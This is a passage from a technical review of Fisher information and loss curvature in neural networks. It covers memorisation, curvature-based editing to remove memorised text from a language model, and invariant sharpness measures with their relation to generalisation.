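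An earlier study found the opposite relationship between the trace and accuracy. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and applied weight decay during different parts of training. Stopping it after about 100 epochs made no measurable difference, but starting it 50 epochs late raised test error from 5% to 7%. Weight decay increased the trace's peak, and among networks with 100% training accuracy, the peak correlated with test accuracy at +0.92. The correlation for the final trace was 0.29 and not statistically significant.

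Weight size can explain much of this conflict. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and in a network with batch normalisation, smaller weights give a larger trace for the same function. They also give a larger effective learning rate, because a step of fixed length changes small weights proportionally more. Golatkar and colleagues found that the effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, slightly stronger than that of the peak trace. They got similar results when they repeated the timing experiments without batch normalisation, but the correlation with the trace comes from networks that used batch normalisation.

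Without normalisation, the trace moves the other way. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that in a two-layer network the trace is proportional to a weighted sum of the squared weights. Shrinking the weights therefore lowers it, and rescaling one layer against the other changes it without changing the function. Such rescaling can partly satisfy a penalty on the trace, but the gains in test accuracy show that the penalty has other effects too. A high peak in the trace goes with worse accuracy when the learning rate varies and with better accuracy when weight decay varies, so these gains don't show that a high trace means a lot of stored information.

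### Shared directions and lone ones

The trace of F is the sum of its eigenvalues, but the eigenvectors can show which directions in weight space affect the output for many inputs and which for only a few. For example, in a regression network with one output, F is the average of the squared slopes of the output. Suppose that for 999 of 1,000 inputs, the output depends only on weight a, with slope 1. For the remaining input, a memorised exception, the output depends only on weight b, with slope 5.

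| | Weight a | Weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information from one input that uses the weight | 1 | 25 |
| Eigenvalue of F over all 1,000 inputs | 0.999 | 0.025 |
| Eigenvalue of F without the memorised input | 1 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue over all inputs, with b written in units ten times as large | 0.999 | 2.5 |

Taken alone, the memorised input has a loss that rises 25 times as steeply as that of any other input. When the loss is averaged over all inputs, the memorised input's direction is 40 times as flat as the shared direction, because the other 999 inputs contribute nothing along it. Individual memorised examples can therefore be sharp even though memorisation occupies flat directions of the average. Which direction is sharper also depends on which inputs are averaged and on the units of the weights.

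Directions with small eigenvalues can together hold most of the stored information. In the Gaussian code with λ = 1 and β = 1/1,000, a direction with eigenvalue f takes about ½ log(1 + 1,000f) nats to encode, which is 3.5 for weight a and 1.6 for weight b. If 100 inputs were exceptions, each with its own weight, those weights would take about 163 nats together, while the shared weight would still take only 3.4.

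The argument holds only if each exception has its own direction. If all 100 exceptions relied on the same weight with slope 5, that weight's eigenvalue would be 2.5, larger than the shared direction's eigenvalue.

### Removing memorised text from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this difference to make a language model forget text it could recite. The model was OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, and they estimated F with K-FAC from about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix, K-FAC gives a set of input directions and a set of output directions. Each pair of one input and one output direction is a direction in weight space, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two directions' eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues wrote the weight matrix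 as a sum over these pairs, kept the highest-curvature pairs that together held 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two matrices in each of three neighbouring layers.

They tested whether the edited model, given 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised from its training data, produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on famous historical quotations. The table compares the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to switch off, and with an edit based on the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD sorts the directions of a weight matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and it uses no data.

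| | Original model | Curvature edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the curvature edit raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.18 nats per token. It also suppressed quotations that nobody had marked for removal, while BalancedSubnet mostly left them in place. But the SVD edit did nearly as well without a Fisher matrix. The curvature edit had a clearer lead in a 1-billion-parameter version of the model, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. Both edits relied partly on labels, because Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

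The edit damaged some abilities much more than others. The model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with the relevant text. It kept 74–86% on questions that required remembered facts, and 66–74% on arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on facts about rarer relations. For example, it fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

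Arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that few inputs use, and Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which. In either case, low curvature marks directions that matter to few inputs, and not all of these directions hold memorised text.

Multiplying a whole weight matrix by a number divides all its curvatures by the same factor. Their order and the 60% cut-off stay the same, so rescaling entire layers would not affect the edit. Rescaling single units changes the eigenvectors, so it would generally alter the edit. The model's confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that can recite a passage predicts its tokens with near certainty, so the passage would add little to F even if its directions were widely shared.

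They also tested an image classifier with 86 million parameters, trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the Fisher edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit recovered the true label for 58.9% and left accuracy on new images at 67.8%, so using the Fisher directions made more of a difference here.

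*CurvDelta* (2026) confines new learning and unlearning to weight directions that K-FAC estimates to have low curvature, to minimise disturbance to the rest of the model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. The point where curvature on new images separates from curvature on training images marks the start of memorisation, but the curvature at a single image doesn't indicate how often the model copies it.

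### Networks forced to memorise

Language models don't come with a list of what they memorised and what they worked out, so Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, used training data that required memorisation. They trained one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, about 1% of the training set, and another on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed to wrong ones. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy, which they could do only by memorising.

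They then computed the exact Fisher matrix of one layer at a time, without the K-FAC approximation, and averaged over the classes instead of sampling labels. They projected the layer's weights onto the matrix's top k eigenvectors, deleting the remaining components. They left the other layers unchanged except for the batch-normalisation statistics, which they re-estimated.

In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions gave near-maximum accuracy on ordinary photographs, whether from the training set or new, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, about 5% of the directions held almost all the predictive information. Accuracy on all three sets of images rose together as more directions were kept, so no cutoff could lower accuracy on the noise images without also lowering it on the photographs.

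When networks were trained with some wrong labels, the result depended on the data used to compute F. In the third layer from the end, when F was computed from only correctly labelled images, the top directions restored accuracy on ordinary images before they restored the memorised labels, and the network gave many mislabelled images their true class. The separation was much weaker when the sample included mislabelled images, or when directions were ranked across all layers at once. The toy example shows why the sample matters, since leaving out the memorised input sets the eigenvalue of its direction to zero. This seriously limits the method's use for cleaning up real networks, because obtaining a clean sample requires knowing which labels are wrong.

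Bernstein and colleagues also tested the averaging argument directly by measuring each input's contribution to each eigenvalue in the first layer. In the network with noise images, photographs dominated the largest eigenvalues and noise images the smallest, as expected from the argument. In the network with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in the same proportion across all the eigenvalues. This is less surprising given that a mislabelled photograph of a cat still has a cat's features. But it means that single examples having directions to themselves can't fully explain how a network memorises wrong labels.

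The memorised noise images shared directions with each other that photographs hardly used. With ten classes, the Fisher matrix of one image has at most nine directions with nonzero eigenvalues. Deleting all nine for a single noise image cut accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. Deleting the directions of a photograph left accuracy on the noise images at 99.9%.

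All these comparisons are between inputs to the same trained network, so differences in learning rate or weight decay can't produce them. Rescaling whole layers would also leave the single-layer results unchanged, for the same reason as in the language-model edit. It can change the ranking across all layers, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 divides its eigenvalues by 100 and can push its directions below those of every other layer. Bernstein and colleagues also note that F describes small steps, while deleting most of a layer's directions is a very large one, so it is not obvious why a local measurement should predict its effect.

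In their third experiment, they trained a small transformer on sequences of pairs x and y, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with the same weights throughout a sequence. The model had to work out the weights from the examples in the sequence. Training used a limited set of weightings, and the model first got better at new weightings, then worse as it memorised the ones in the training set. Projecting one fully connected block onto its top Fisher directions recovered about half the lost performance on new weightings but reduced performance on the memorised ones. Projecting any other part of the model reduced performance on both.

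They explain the effect with a linear model that has r informative features and d "barcode" features. The barcodes are random numbers that identify an example without carrying any information about its label. When some training labels are wrong, the barcodes correlate with the errors by chance, and least squares uses them to fit the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on clean test data by

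σ² d / (n − r − d − 1)

where n is the number of examples and σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 10 informative features and 100 barcodes, the gain is 0.11σ² for 1,000 examples and 0.01σ² for 10,000.

For a linear model with squared error, F is the average of xxᵀ, so its eigenvalues are roughly the variances of the features. The barcodes have variance 1, and an informative feature stands out from them only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or 1.32 with 1,000 examples. Weaker informative features mix with the barcodes, so the projection deletes useful knowledge along with the noise. When few labels are wrong, the model does best if it keeps every direction.

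The barcodes rank low partly because of the units. Multiplying each barcode feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but raises the barcode eigenvalues to about 100. If the informative features have variances of 2 or 3, a projection onto the top directions would then keep the barcodes and delete the informative features. In real networks, by contrast, standard initialisation and small training steps keep neighbouring layers roughly balanced. This may be why Fisher directions separate shared features from memorised ones in networks as different as a small ResNet and a language model.

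## Sharpness measures built to be invariant

Several researchers have designed sharpness measures that keep their value when someone rescales a layer or writes the weights in new units. The measures differ in which changes they are invariant to.

| Measure | What it computes | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relative flatness | curvature of a layer combined with the size of its weights | rescaling whole layers |
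| Rényi sharpness | how unevenly one layer's curvature spreads over directions | rescaling whole layers |
| Fisher–Rao norm | θᵀFθ | rescaling layers or single units, and any linear change of coordinates |
| Geodesic sharpness | highest loss within a ball shaped by the network's symmetries | the symmetries used to shape the ball, including those of attention layers |
| Information geometric sharpness | tr(F⁺C) | any smooth, invertible reparameterisation or symmetry |
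| Riemannian sharpness | tr(F⁻¹H) | any smooth, invertible reparameterisation, at a minimum where F has an inverse |

The measures that ignore the most changes turn out to depend very little on curvature.

### Rescaling layers

Liang, Poggio and colleagues proposed the Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀFθ, in 2019 as a measure of a network's capacity. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx with ab = 1, it equals 4a²b² = 4 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

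The same holds for larger ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying every weight by 1 + t multiplies the logits of a network with L layers by (1 + t)^L, so the Jacobian of the logits times θ is L times the logits. θᵀFθ is therefore L² times the variance of the logits under the predicted probabilities, averaged over inputs. It depends only on the network's predictions and depth. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 on every input, the variance is 0.42, so a two-layer network has a norm of 1.70.

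The norm still depends on the choice of origin. Replacing a by a′ = a + 1 leaves F unchanged but moves the point (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the norm rises from 4 to 9. Jang and colleagues tested a nonlinear change of coordinates, from Dinh and colleagues, that stretches or compresses the space around a minimum. It greatly changed the Fisher–Rao norm, the trace of the Hessian H and relative flatness.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies curvature by the size of the weights, so that a rescaling cancels. Let W be the last layer's weight matrix, with one row per class, and let v be the activations that feed it. For one example with predicted probabilities p, the last layer's relative flatness is

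‖v‖² tr(Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W)

Doubling v and halving W changes nothing. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum.

Some researchers replace this formula with a simpler upper bound, ‖W‖² ‖v‖² (1 − Σpᵢ²), and Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the replacement loses an invariance. Adding the same vector to every row of W adds a constant to every logit, which softmax ignores. The exact formula ignores it too, but the bound grows with ‖W‖². With a single activation of 1, three equivalent sets of weights give:

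| Last-layer weights | Exact relative flatness | Upper bound | Upper bound after subtracting the mean row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.98 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.42 | 179 | 0.98 |

Other researchers had put the bound into the training loss to test whether networks need flatness to generalise. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifting the rows of one network in each pair to make its bound 100 times as large. After one training step with the bound in the loss, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. In five image classifiers, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. When the loss used the bound after subtracting the mean row, the predictions within each pair still agreed to within rounding error.

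The factor of 100 was a deliberate exaggeration. In ordinary image classifiers, the bound started 10–12% above its centred value, and weight decay removed most of that difference. But a common convention fixes one class's row at zero, and this alone doubles the bound on average.

The bound was also used to certify that small changes to an input can't raise the loss by more than a set amount. Opazo found a separate error in this certificate. It omits the slope of the loss on the individual example, which can be nonzero at a minimum because only the average slope over the training set has to be zero there. In a counterexample with three training points, the loss rose by more than 210 times the amount the certificate allowed.

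Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature spreads over directions, and not on its total. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum, which gives fractions qᵢ, and define the sharpness as

−(1/(1 − α)) log Σ qᵢ^α

This is the negative of the Rényi entropy of a chosen order α. With α = 0.5, the eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1 give −1.39, while 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.72. Both sets add up to 4, but the second counts as sharper.

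Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so the fractions don't change, but rescaling a single hidden unit can change them. Suppose a layer has two incoming weights, one for each of two hidden units, and its Hessian is diagonal with both eigenvalues equal to 1. Dividing one unit's incoming weight by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 1 and 100 and the sharpness rises from −0.69 to −0.18.

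Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks and a small vision transformer on three image datasets with different learning rates, optimisers and weight decay. Their measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap better than the trace of H or the Fisher–Rao norm did. However, they plotted results for whichever order α gave the highest correlation in each case, which favours a measure with an adjustable order. They also give a rule for choosing α from the shape of the spectrum, which agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

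### Symmetries of attention layers

The attention layers of a transformer have many more symmetries than a pair of ReLU layers. Some pairs of weight matrices G and K in these layers affect the output only through the product GKᵀ. Replacing G by GA⁻¹ and K by KAᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Rescaling is the special case in which A is a multiple of the identity.

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, count the redundant directions. An attention layer of width d has 4d² weights and two such symmetries, each with d² dimensions, so half of its weight space is redundant. At a width of 64, that is 8,192 of 16,384 dimensions. They suggest that this is why earlier sharpness measures, which correct only for rescaling, correlate weakly with generalisation in transformers.

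Their measure, geodesic sharpness, is the largest rise in loss within a ball around the trained weights, like the ball measure of Dinh and colleagues. But geodesic sharpness uses a metric that gives corresponding steps the same length at equivalent points, includes only steps at right angles to the symmetry directions, and follows geodesics (the equivalent of straight lines under that metric).

In the two-weight network, one suitable metric defines the squared length of a small step as da²/a² + db²/b². Moving along the curve ab = 1 leaves the network's output unchanged, and the geodesics at right angles to this curve multiply both weights by the same factor. Along a geodesic of length ρ, ab grows by a factor of at most exp(√2 ρ). With ρ = 1, the loss ½(ab − 1)² therefore reaches at most 4.85 from either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

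A straight step of the same initial length gives 1.83 at both points. This straight-line version is an existing measure called adaptive sharpness, which considers each weight's change relative to the weight's size. Da Silva and colleagues found that following the curve, not just its initial direction, was crucial for a strong correlation with generalisation in large vision transformers and language models.

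The symmetries don't determine a unique metric. Da Silva and colleagues use two that satisfy their requirements and compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner, the matrix that an optimiser applies to the gradient before each step. The sharpness value is therefore the same across equivalent networks but still depends on which metric is chosen.

### Slopes measured by the predictions

Jang and colleagues use the Fisher matrix as the metric. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i. Their information geometric sharpness is

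average over examples of gᵢᵀ F⁺ gᵢ

F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and keeps the zero eigenvalues at zero. Each term gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ is a single number, so it equals its own trace, which can be rewritten as tr(F⁺gᵢgᵢᵀ). The average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training labels is the empirical Fisher C, so the measure is tr(F⁺C).

Pseudoinverses generally depend on the coordinates, so the invariance needs an argument. Write gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ as the largest value, over all steps s that change some prediction, of

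(gᵢ · s)² / (sᵀF s)

The numerator is the squared change in the example's loss, and the denominator is the squared Fisher length of the step. Neither depends on the coordinates, so the maximum does not either. The two expressions agree because a step s that leaves every training prediction unchanged has gᵢ · s = 0 for every i. The maximum is also unchanged under the rescaling symmetry, because corresponding steps at equivalent points change the predictions equally.

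In the two-weight network, gᵢ is the error on example i times the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. That gradient cancels, leaving an average of the squared errors, weighted by x². This average is the same at weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and it is zero at a perfect fit.

### Takeuchi's criterion

The reason for combining F and C comes from the statistician Kei Takeuchi's classical estimate of the generalisation gap. Let θ₀ be the weights with the lowest expected loss on new data, and θ̂ the weights that minimise the loss on N training examples. To first order, θ̂ − θ₀ is −H⁻¹ times the average training gradient at θ₀. That average has covariance C/N, so θ̂ − θ₀ has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/N.

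The error raises the expected test loss above its minimum by half the trace of H times this covariance, which is tr(H⁻¹C)/(2N). The training loss at θ̂ is below its value at θ₀ by the same expected amount. Adding the two gives

expected generalisation gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C) / N

H and C are averages over the true data distribution. If the model can represent that distribution, C equals H and the gap is the number of parameters divided by N, which is the correction used in Akaike's information criterion. For a coin estimated from 100 tosses, the expected gap is 0.01 nats per toss.

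The derivation assumes that H is invertible and that there are many more examples than parameters. Neither is usually true of a neural network. With a million weights and 60,000 examples, Akaike's formula predicts a gap of 16.7 nats.

Jang and colleagues replace H with F, which approximates it after enough training, and replace the true distribution with the training examples. They compared the result with other measures on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

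| Measure | Correlation with the gap, MNIST | Correlation with the gap, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| tr(F⁺C) | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Trace of H | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| Relative flatness | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.366 | 0.233 |

The invariant measure ranked first on both datasets, but by a small margin. On MNIST it accounts for 44% of the variance in the gap, compared with 37% for the trace of H.

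Jang and colleagues also connect their measure to the margin, the distance between an example and the decision boundary. They estimate how far the weights must move along each eigenvector of F to put an example on the boundary, and show that lower sharpness goes with longer distances. The estimate extrapolates the loss linearly, which works poorly for confident predictions. At p = 0.9, it implies that the logit must change by 5.9 to reach the boundary, when the true change is 2.2. At p = 0.99, it implies 68 instead of 4.6.

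### What full invariance leaves out

One training example with two classes shows what the measure responds to. If the model gives the correct label probability p, and z′ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights, then g is −(1 − p)z′ and F is p(1 − p)z′z′ᵀ. The gradient z′ cancels, leaving

gᵀF⁺g = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p

This is 0.111 at p = 0.9 and 0.0101 at p = 0.99. It equals exp(loss) − 1, so it contains the same information as the loss on that example.

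The result extends to large networks. Suppose that for every training example, some step in the weights changes the prediction on that example and no other. Only that example contributes to the step's Fisher length, with weight 1/N, so the ratio of squared slope to squared length is N(1 − p)/p. No other step gives a larger ratio, because the other examples can only add to the length. The exact measure is then the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ over the training set.

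Dividing by N, as Takeuchi's criterion does, gives a predicted generalisation gap of about the average training loss when that loss is small. With 60,000 images and ten classes, such independence requires at least 540,000 weights, and many networks have more. In such networks the exact tr(F⁺C) gives no information about curvature beyond what the training loss gives. Approximations to F may give different results because they don't preserve the cancellation.

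The measure can also mislead when a network memorises its training set, because every pᵢ approaches 1 and the measure falls to zero, even if confident mistakes are raising the test loss. Thomas and colleagues found earlier that Takeuchi's criterion predicts the gap well when the averages use test data. This avoids the problem but requires the data that the criterion was supposed to replace.

Replacing C with H removes the labels' direct influence but creates another problem. If H equals F, then tr(F⁺H) = tr(F⁺F), which is the rank of F. Each nonzero eigenvalue of F contributes exactly 1, whatever its size, so the measure can't distinguish between minima where F has the same rank, however much their curvature differs.

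Any variation in tr(F⁻¹H) therefore comes from differences between H and F, such as prediction errors that don't cancel, so it is unclear why a smaller value should be better. Takeuchi's formula predicts a gap of tr(H⁻¹C)/N. If C is close to F, a direction in which H is twice F adds 2 to tr(F⁻¹H) but only ½ to tr(H⁻¹C).

### Riemannian sharpness in practice

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) call tr(F⁻¹H) the Riemannian sharpness. They argue that SGD is biased toward minima where this quantity is small, and that such minima generalise better.

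Their assumptions conflict. They assume that F is invertible near every minimum, that the network has more weights than it needs, and that the training loss is zero at every minimum. But F is singular when the weights outnumber the independent predictions. With cross-entropy, zero loss also requires infinite logits, where F vanishes. With squared error, zero loss makes H equal to F, so every minimum with an invertible F would have the same Riemannian sharpness, equal to the number of weights.

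The argument about SGD also has a gap. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the gradient noise has a covariance proportional to F and conclude that the probability of finding SGD at weights θ is proportional to exp(−(B/η)L(θ)), where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. This distribution satisfies their own balance equation in general only if F is twice the identity matrix. They then estimate the probability of ending in a basin, and this estimate depends only on det H. They acknowledge that F enters the formula only because they multiply and divide by its determinant.

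Their generalisation bound also has sharpness in the denominator, so it wrongly gets tighter as sharpness increases, although the text describes the opposite.

The full F is too large to invert, so the experiments use

Σ Hᵢᵢ / (Fᵢᵢ + c)

where c is a small damping constant. Ahmed and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Each row below averages three runs of SGD with a learning rate of 0.01.

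| Data and batch size | Trace of H | Riemannian sharpness | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 | 0.8 | 388 | 485 | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 128 | 24.6 | 12,285 | 499 | 98.1% |
| MNIST, 512 | 143.7 | 71,656 | 499 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 299 | 128,412 | 429 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 128 | 826 | 386,247 | 468 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 | 1,659 | 802,797 | 484 | 76.6% |

On MNIST the invariant measure stays at about 500 times the trace of H, so the two measures rank the networks identically. The formula gives this steady ratio if every denominator is close to 0.002. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, H and F have the same diagonal, so an exact calculation without damping would give 1 for every weight that affects the predictions. The 185-fold rise on MNIST must therefore come from the damping or from errors in the estimates.

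The results don't match the predicted scaling closely either. The theory predicts that sharpness grows in proportion to batch size, so it should be 16 times as high with batches of 512 as with batches of 32. On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the sharpness from 386,314 to 95,287, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.9%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and conclude that the measure is informative only once training has converged.

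They also report that their estimate changes when they rescale the layers, though much less than the trace of H does. They attribute this to the diagonal approximation, but a diagonal estimate without damping would stay the same, because rescaling layers multiplies each weight by its own factor and so changes Hᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ by the same factor. The damping constant c breaks the invariance because it doesn't change with the units of the weights.

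### Counting directions above a threshold

Damping turns the rank into something that can distinguish minima. If H equals F and we add c to every eigenvalue of F before inverting it, tr((F + cI)⁻¹H) becomes

Σ h/(h + c), summed over the eigenvalues h of H

This sum is the soft rank, which roughly counts the directions with curvature above c. With c = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.99, an eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes 0.5, and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 contributes 0.01.

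The soft rank is closely related to two earlier quantities. The first is the length of the Gaussian code for the weights, to which each direction adds ½ log(1 + h/c) nats, with c = β/λ² in the notation used there. Dividing c by e lengthens the code by about half the soft rank. The second is the sampling estimate of the learning coefficient in the Pythia language models, which equals half the soft rank at c = 10 if the loss is quadratic.

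The constant c that makes the soft rank informative also makes it depend on the coordinates. In the two-weight network, the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

| Constant c | Soft rank at (1, 1) | Soft rank at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.99999 |

When c is small, the measure gives the two equivalent networks almost the same value, but it gives nearly that value to any other network of equal rank whose nonzero eigenvalues are well above c. When c is large, it gives different values to different minima, but also to two networks that compute the same function.

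*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) sets c to the weight decay coefficient used in training, where weight decay adds ½c‖θ‖² to the loss. This penalty depends on the scale of the weights, so a rescaled copy of a network is no longer an equally good solution to the training problem. The units therefore come from training rather than from a researcher's later choice.

Weight decay replaces H with H + cI in Takeuchi's formula, so the expected gap becomes tr(C(H + cI)⁻¹)/N. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, and its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs, then C, F and H are equal. The gap is then approximately the soft rank divided by N when c is small. A soft rank of 1,000 with 10,000 training examples would give a gap of about 0.1 nats.

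Most trained networks are too confident for this to hold. Shoham and colleagues therefore multiply the soft rank by tr(C)/tr(F), which they interpret as the ratio of the model's squared error to its uncertainty. If a two-class model always assigns probability 0.99 to its preferred label and that label is correct 90% of the time, the ratio is about 9.9. On a training set where the preferred label is always correct, the ratio is 0.0101, the same (1 − p)/p as before.

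They conclude that training data can't provide this factor when a network overfits, because the factor goes to zero on the training set while growing on new data. The soft rank of F, which doesn't use the labels, is much more stable.

To test it, they trained two fully connected networks and one convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They varied the number of training examples from 5,000 to 20,000, along with the weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They compared measures by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. All the measures below use F computed from the training inputs.

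| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank of F | 0.84 |
| ½ log det(F/c + I) | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, K-FAC approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal of F only | 0.68 |
| Trace of F | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue of F | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.84 means that the soft rank ordered 92% of the pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the trace and 54% for the largest eigenvalue. The log-determinant, the logarithmic part of the Gaussian code, did almost as well as the soft rank.

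Part of this advantage may come from the weight decay coefficient c, which appears in the soft rank and log-determinant but not in the trace or largest eigenvalue. The experiments varied weight decay, which affects the gap directly. An experiment with the same weight decay in every run would show how much of the advantage comes from c. The correlation also weakened among the networks that overfitted most, as expected from the argument about the missing factor.

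Shoham and colleagues proved that approximating F by ignoring the interactions between blocks of weights never lowers the soft rank. In the two-weight network at (1, 1) with c = 0.01, the true soft rank is 0.995, but using only the diagonal of F gives 1.98, because it counts the two weights as separate directions.

### Training with invariant sharpness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers sharpness during training. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The direction depends on how we measure distance. If the distance is ordinary length, the step is ρ∇L/‖∇L‖. Kim and colleagues proposed Fisher SAM in 2022, which uses Fisher length instead. When F has an inverse, its step is

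ρ F⁻¹∇L / √(∇Lᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L)

This is the natural gradient ascent direction. Jang and colleagues use the same direction to lower their measure. The loss at θ + ρF⁺∇L is approximately L + ρ∇LᵀF⁺∇L, so minimising the loss at the shifted point also penalises a version of tr(F⁺C) that uses the average gradient of each batch. They approximate F⁺ with EK-FAC and compare the method with SGD, SAM and adaptive SAM (ASAM), which uses the adaptive sharpness described above.

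| Network and data | SGD | SAM | ASAM | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.13% | 98.62% | 98.65% | 98.65% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 92.75% | 93.61% | 93.78% | 93.81% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.08% | 95.22% | 95.36% | 94.96% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.98% | 96.70% | 97.03% | 96.57% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 72.25% | 73.69% | 73.61% | 74.24% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 73.14% | 75.90% | 75.87% | 76.07% |
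| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.55% | 82.20% | 82.38% | 82.44% |

These test accuracies are averages over three runs. The method beat SGD every time but scored close to SAM and ASAM, and most of the differences on CIFAR-100 are within the standard errors of up to 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues compared Fisher SAM with other methods, using five runs per method. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56, Fisher SAM and ordinary SAM both reached 74.9% accuracy, and SGD reached 72.6%. On the larger TinyImageNet dataset, Fisher SAM reached 61.2% and SAM 60.7%, with standard errors of about 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points. A method that penalises an approximation of Rényi sharpness did better, reaching 75.7% on CIFAR-100 and 63.3% on TinyImageNet.

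That approximation replaces the Hessian with the squared entries of the average gradient, which are zero at a minimum whatever the curvature. The gain therefore doesn't show that the Rényi sharpness itself was responsible.

These methods make the uphill step invariant, but each still applies the resulting gradient with ordinary SGD, which follows different paths in different coordinates, so the training method as a whole is not invariant.

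## Does flatness predict generalisation?

Researchers make three different claims about flat minima. The first is that, among trained networks, flatter ones tend to generalise better. The second is that making a network flatter improves its results on new data. The third and strongest is that any network at a sufficiently flat minimum generalises well. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because if a high learning rate produces both flat minima and good test results, the two are correlated even when flattening a network by other means does nothing. Nor does the second imply the third, since flattening could help most networks even if a few very flat ones generalise poorly.

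### Correlations across trained networks

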